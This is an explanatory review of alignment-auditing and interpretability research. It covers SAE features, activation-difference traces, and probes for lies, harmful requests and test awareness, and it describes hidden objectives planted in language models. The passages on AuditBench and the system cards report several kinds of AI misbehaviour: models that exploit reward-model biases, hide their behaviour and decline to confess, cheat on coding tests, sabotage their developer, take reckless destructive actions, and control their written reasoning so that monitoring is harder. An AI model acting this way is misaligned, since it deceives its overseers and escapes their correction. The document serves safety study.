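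*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the original study found the objective. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* then tested AI agents on the same task, letting them chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to success. Anthropic also used this audit while developing the agents, so they may succeed less often on models that weren't used in their development.

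### The objective or the documents about it

The SAE's training data in the original audit included the synthetic documents, so the SAE could learn features for their content whether or not the model pursued the objective the documents described.

The replication removed this advantage by using Goodfire's standard SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. The team added up each feature's activation on the token that opens the assistant's turn, then inspected the 20 strongest features. One fired in conversations where the model put a country's population in parentheses, used needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. It also fired on the synthetic documents, including mentions of an Oxford study that supposedly discovered the biases. In the original Llama, the same feature fired mainly on technical text, such as chemistry and machine learning.

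Sheshadri and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned a common mechanism behind these habits. But the documents describe the same habits, so a feature that encodes material from the documents would fire in the same places. The replication reports no ablation to test whether the feature drives the behaviour.

Training a second copy of the model on documents in which reward models *penalize* these habits could separate the explanations, because the topics would stay the same while the objective reversed. If the feature fired equally in both copies on the same text, it would be tracking the topics. Ablating the feature and measuring whether the model still exploits the five held-out biases would test the feature's role more directly.

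The difference hardly matters for winning the audit, because the documents state the objective and an auditor who finds them has the answer. It matters much more for other models, because nobody writes thousands of documents about a goal that emerges by accident. Like the viral feature in *Decode-gLM*, this feature is good evidence about the training data, but anything else it suggests needs further testing. The replication team did not run an audit and is unsure whether the feature would have helped with one.

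### Traces of fine-tuning on unrelated text

Planted behaviours can leave marks that are much easier to find than the behaviour itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary text and averaged the difference in activations:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\right)$$

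Here $h_j(x_n)$ is the middle-layer activation at token $j$ of passage $x_n$, before (base) or after (ft) fine-tuning, and $N = 10{,}000$. They used only the first five tokens of each passage. To interpret $\bar\delta_j$, they either inserted it into a simple prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted, or added it to the model's activations while the model generated text.

The passages were unrelated to the fine-tuning data, yet the differences revealed its subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, "Culinary" was among the top tokens. When the team steered that model with the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model gave a method for baking a cake.

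The team then had an AI agent guess the purpose of fine-tuning for 33 models and graded its answers from 1 to 5.

| What the agent could use | Broad purpose found (grade 2 or more) | Details found (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions only | 39% | 1% |

A trace can also contain information that a reader would not find in the data. One model learned to prefer cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and its top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The difference showed what the training had done to the model, though this is only one example.

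The explanation offered by Minder and colleagues is overfitting. If every training document concerns baking, a model can lower its loss by shifting its activations toward baking all the time. They tested this by restoring the original model's value along the direction of the trace and leaving the rest alone:

$$\tilde h^{\text{ft}} = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

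$P$ keeps only the part of an activation along $\bar\delta$, and $I - P$ keeps the rest. All three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, as overfitting would imply. The third, Gemma 3 1B, had changed so much that the result was hard to interpret.

Mixing 4,000 ordinary web passages into 40,000 synthetic fine-tuning documents substantially weakened the trace. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the baseline level, but the model also learned the false facts less well. With equal amounts of both kinds of text, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2. The broad fine-tuning that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

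Models built for audit research may be easier to interpret than commercial models, because most of them are fine-tuned narrowly on one subject, while a commercial model's training covers thousands. An unwanted goal that arose from such varied training would probably not shift the model's activations on every web page.

### Audits of 56 models

AuditBench shows how much the training method matters to an audit. The team planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour with either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess. Using every combination gave 56 models. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of the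 agent's 10 final guesses described the planted behaviour.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts and did not look inside the model under audit. SAEs gave little benefit for any type of training. When the model had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, the five tools that used internal activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger concealment training, they made the agent slightly worse. The advantage on document-trained models fits Minder and colleagues' finding that such training leaves obvious traces.

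SAEs did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this once in 16 attempts with chat alone and eight times with SAE features, several of which concerned AI governance. However, two of the tools that only wrote prompts found it 15 times.

Another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that gave the expected test results. The SAE correctly identified features for the input and output format of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. An auditor can therefore have accurate feature labels and still not reach the right hypothesis.

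Steering with an "honesty" direction lowered success the most, to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. The direction seems to have encouraged models to confess whether or not they had a fault.

These results may understate how useful SAEs are. The tool recorded features on only 50 general prompts, so it could easily miss a behaviour that appears in special circumstances. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect tool design to matter less as agents improve.

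A test of Anthropic's full audit procedure was more encouraging. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The three models had not been trained to hide their sabotage, so the result applies only to open sabotage.

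### Detectors for lies and deception

Auditors who already know what to look for usually use a linear probe. Like the profession classifiers trained on biased biographies, a probe can pick up any other difference between its two groups of examples.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes on 8,916 answers from three language models. Half the answers came from the ordinary assistant, and half from the same models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In this first test, the prompt alone reveals which answers are false, so the team also placed the true and false answers after the same character's prompt.

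A third test removed role-play. The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the model's answer is either (13), which is true but breaks the instruction, or [11], which is false but follows it. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| Probe and its training examples | Different prompts | Same character's prompt | True answer breaks the instruction |
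|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE: facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Cooney: replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Cundy: answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe: facts, including some where the prompt demands a false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Nearly all the older probes scored below 0.5 on the arithmetic test, so they were mostly detecting whether an answer followed the instruction. The one exception had a direction that was reversed on several other tests.

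The role-play results depend partly on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count any answer that contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says. But if a model playing a flat-earther isn't lying, a probe that follows the character's beliefs is working properly. This defence doesn't apply to the arithmetic test, which involves no character.

The new probe's perfect score on that test is unsurprising, because the team designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. Its score of 0.976 with characters is more informative, because its training data included none. Other confounds probably remain, though. In Gemma 4 31B, the Cooney probe was nearly perfect on all three of the team's tests for known confounds but scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt.

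*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, far more than the choice of training data or layer. The best single probe raised AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper bound, because the probes were chosen after their results were known. The paper infers that deception is too varied for one detector. But each prompt may have introduced its own confound, which would also make the prompt matter this much.

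### Detectors for harmful requests

Probes for harmful requests can fail even more completely on new data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one set of harmless requests and one set of harmful ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, one probe was 99.4% accurate on held-out requests from the same two sets. It correctly classified 94.6% of requests in a new harmless set but detected only 0.5% and 0.4% of those in two new harmful sets, so it was labeling almost all the new requests harmless. Across seven models, no probe detected more than 43.4% of the requests in either new harmful set.

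A classifier that counts short runs of words, without using a language model, was 84–100% accurate on the familiar data, so the high scores there did not require any representation of harm.

The team tested what the probes had learned by replacing the dangerous parts of harmful requests while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe for Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified only 20.6% of the harmless requests made this way from one dataset. After the team paraphrased these requests, the probe classified 96.0% correctly, so the phrasing had caused most of the errors. Probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

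The harmless and harmful requests came from different collections, each with its own style, so a probe could separate them by style alone. A feature that appears to encode cell type but tracks the laboratory has the same flaw. The language models may still represent harm, but the probes could fit these training examples without using that representation.

### Detectors for being tested

A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave better during tests than in ordinary use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes to detect this awareness in Llama 3.3 70B and reported that the probes generalized to new prompts. However, test questions usually have numbered options and a fixed layout, so the probes could be detecting that format instead of the model's awareness of being tested.

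In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separately varied the purpose and format of prompts given to Llama 3.1 8B. The standard probe was trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests. A second, *paired* probe was trained on all four combinations of purpose and format. The table shows the percentage of prompts each probe classified as a test.

| Prompt | Standard probe | Paired probe |
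|---|---|---|
| Test question in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test dialogue in casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User's request in casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User's request rewritten in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's output tracked the benchmark format almost perfectly. Rewriting users' requests in an academic tone, without that format, had almost no effect on the output, so the probe was responding to the format rather than to formal language.

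The paired probe looks much better, but it could have learned to recognise the sources of its prompts without representing their purpose. Its training and test prompts came from the same four sources. All the casual test dialogues came from one dataset, and a language model wrote all the reformatted requests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a later study that adds further controls and an SAE analysis, may therefore overstate the result when it describes the probe as recovering "a genuine context signal".

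Another result in the same study strengthens this doubt. The study included 920 prompts from two collections of harmful requests that researchers built for testing models, but neither probe classified any of these prompts as a test. Training the paired probe on three sources and testing it on a fourth would be a fairer check.

### Current practice in system cards

AI companies already use such detectors when they assess new models. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes probing the model's internal representations of being tested and suppressing them during safety tests. If suppression changes a model's behaviour, the representations affect that behaviour. But given Devbunova's results, it would still be unclear whether they encode being tested or the appearance of a test.

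SAE features also help with monitoring. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a pipeline that selected features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and applied them to transcripts sampled during training. This is a sensible use of imperfect detectors because a person can read a flagged transcript and discard a false alarm. The greater risk is that no feature flags a transcript that should be reviewed.

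In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive". Such analyses can measure whether representations related to transgression are active during an action, but the same representations might be active whenever a prompt mentions a rule, even when the model follows it. Comparing forbidden and permitted actions under nearly identical prompts would help to distinguish awareness of transgression from a response to the mention of a rule.

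OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures what it calls *verbalized metagaming*, which is written reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. This is easier to verify than an internal feature because anyone can read the text, but it misses anything the model doesn't write down. Anthropic's Mythos 5 card notes that its model's awareness of tests is "not always verbalized".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, presents its analyses of the model's internals in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment. The main findings in its summary come from behavioural tests, monitoring and outside testing. The summary also reports that Mythos 5.1 is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If so, auditors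 will have more reason to rely on internal detectors, and confounds in those detectors will affect audit conclusions more seriously.

### Hazardous proteins or familiar families

The same question about what a detector measures applies to audits of protein models. *VFUSE* trained SAEs on RFDiffusion3, which designs proteins, and RoseTTAFold3, which predicts their structure. It compared 1,475 pairs of hazardous and harmless proteins of matching length. The best single feature separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.84, and a probe using many features reached 0.848.

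The abstract describes features that fire only on hazardous designs. Suppose the best one really never fires on a harmless protein, and fires on a share $r$ of the hazardous ones. The remaining proteins all tie at zero, and ties count as half, so

$$\text{AUROC} = r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - r) = 0.84$$

which gives $r = 0.68$. The feature would then miss about a third of the hazardous proteins. If it fires more widely than that, it must also produce some false alarms.

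A protein's harmfulness depends on what it does in a particular organism, not on a single physical property. But many harmful proteins come from a limited number of families with characteristic shapes, so a feature for such a shape would score well without representing harm. VFUSE tried to prevent this by grouping similar sequences with MMseqs2 before testing. That removes close relatives, but distant members of one structural family could still end up on both sides of the split.

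The team also found that features distinguished the groups better in deeper layers, and suggested that these layers represent more complex structure. Representing more complex structure would help a feature for protein shape just as much as one for hazard. A better test would include harmless proteins with nearly the same structure as hazardous ones, which a shape detector would wrongly flag, and hazardous proteins from structural families absent from the data used to choose the feature, which it would miss.

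SAE features were not consistently better than the original activations for this task either. A reader of the paper counted three comparisons where probes on SAE features did significantly better and two where probes on the original activations did.

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng and colleagues attribute many of the mixed results for SAEs to whether the user already knows which concept to look for. SAEs do poorly when the user wants to detect, remove or steer toward a known concept, and do better when the user wants a list of concepts that nobody specified in advance.

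Peng and colleagues take their main evidence on known concepts from a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues and a similar one by Wu and colleagues, which covered 500 concepts. In the Wu study, four other methods detected concepts better than SAEs, and prompting and fine-tuning steered models better. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority. Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the original activations, so a classifier trained on it starts at a disadvantage.

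One study used SAEs to find which qualities of news headlines predict how many readers engage with them. The SAE method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or counting words, and human raters found them more helpful. Errors also matter less in discovery, because once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the texts for that concept directly and check the hypothesis without using the activations again. A feature that misses half the examples of a concept might therefore still suggest the right hypothesis, even though it would be a bad detector.

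The stray phrase in Tulu-3 and the contaminated genomes fit this account because in both cases a feature led researchers to a fault that they could then confirm in the data. SHIFT fits less well because it uses unsupervised features to remove a bias that someone has to recognise.

Peng and colleagues discuss two objections to their argument. The most important problems may involve known concepts, such as making a model less sycophantic, and then being good at discovery is little reason to use SAEs. The distinction between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones may also be too sharp, since newer methods have made SAEs more competitive on known concepts.

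AuditBench is harder to reconcile with their position. Its investigator had to discover an unknown behaviour, a task that should suit SAEs, but the SAEs helped little and varied prompts worked far better. Weaknesses in that particular SAE tool may explain some of this. But the result also suggests that a long list of possible concepts isn't very useful unless the investigator can tell which ones matter.

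Labelling texts by hand would show when a feature's description is wrong, but it would miss an artifact that is present throughout the dataset, as would testing on held-out data. Suppose a website gives its headlines about protests the best position on the page. Labelling more of its headlines by hand would still make protests appear to attract readers. Data from a site that places its headlines at random could show whether the position was responsible.
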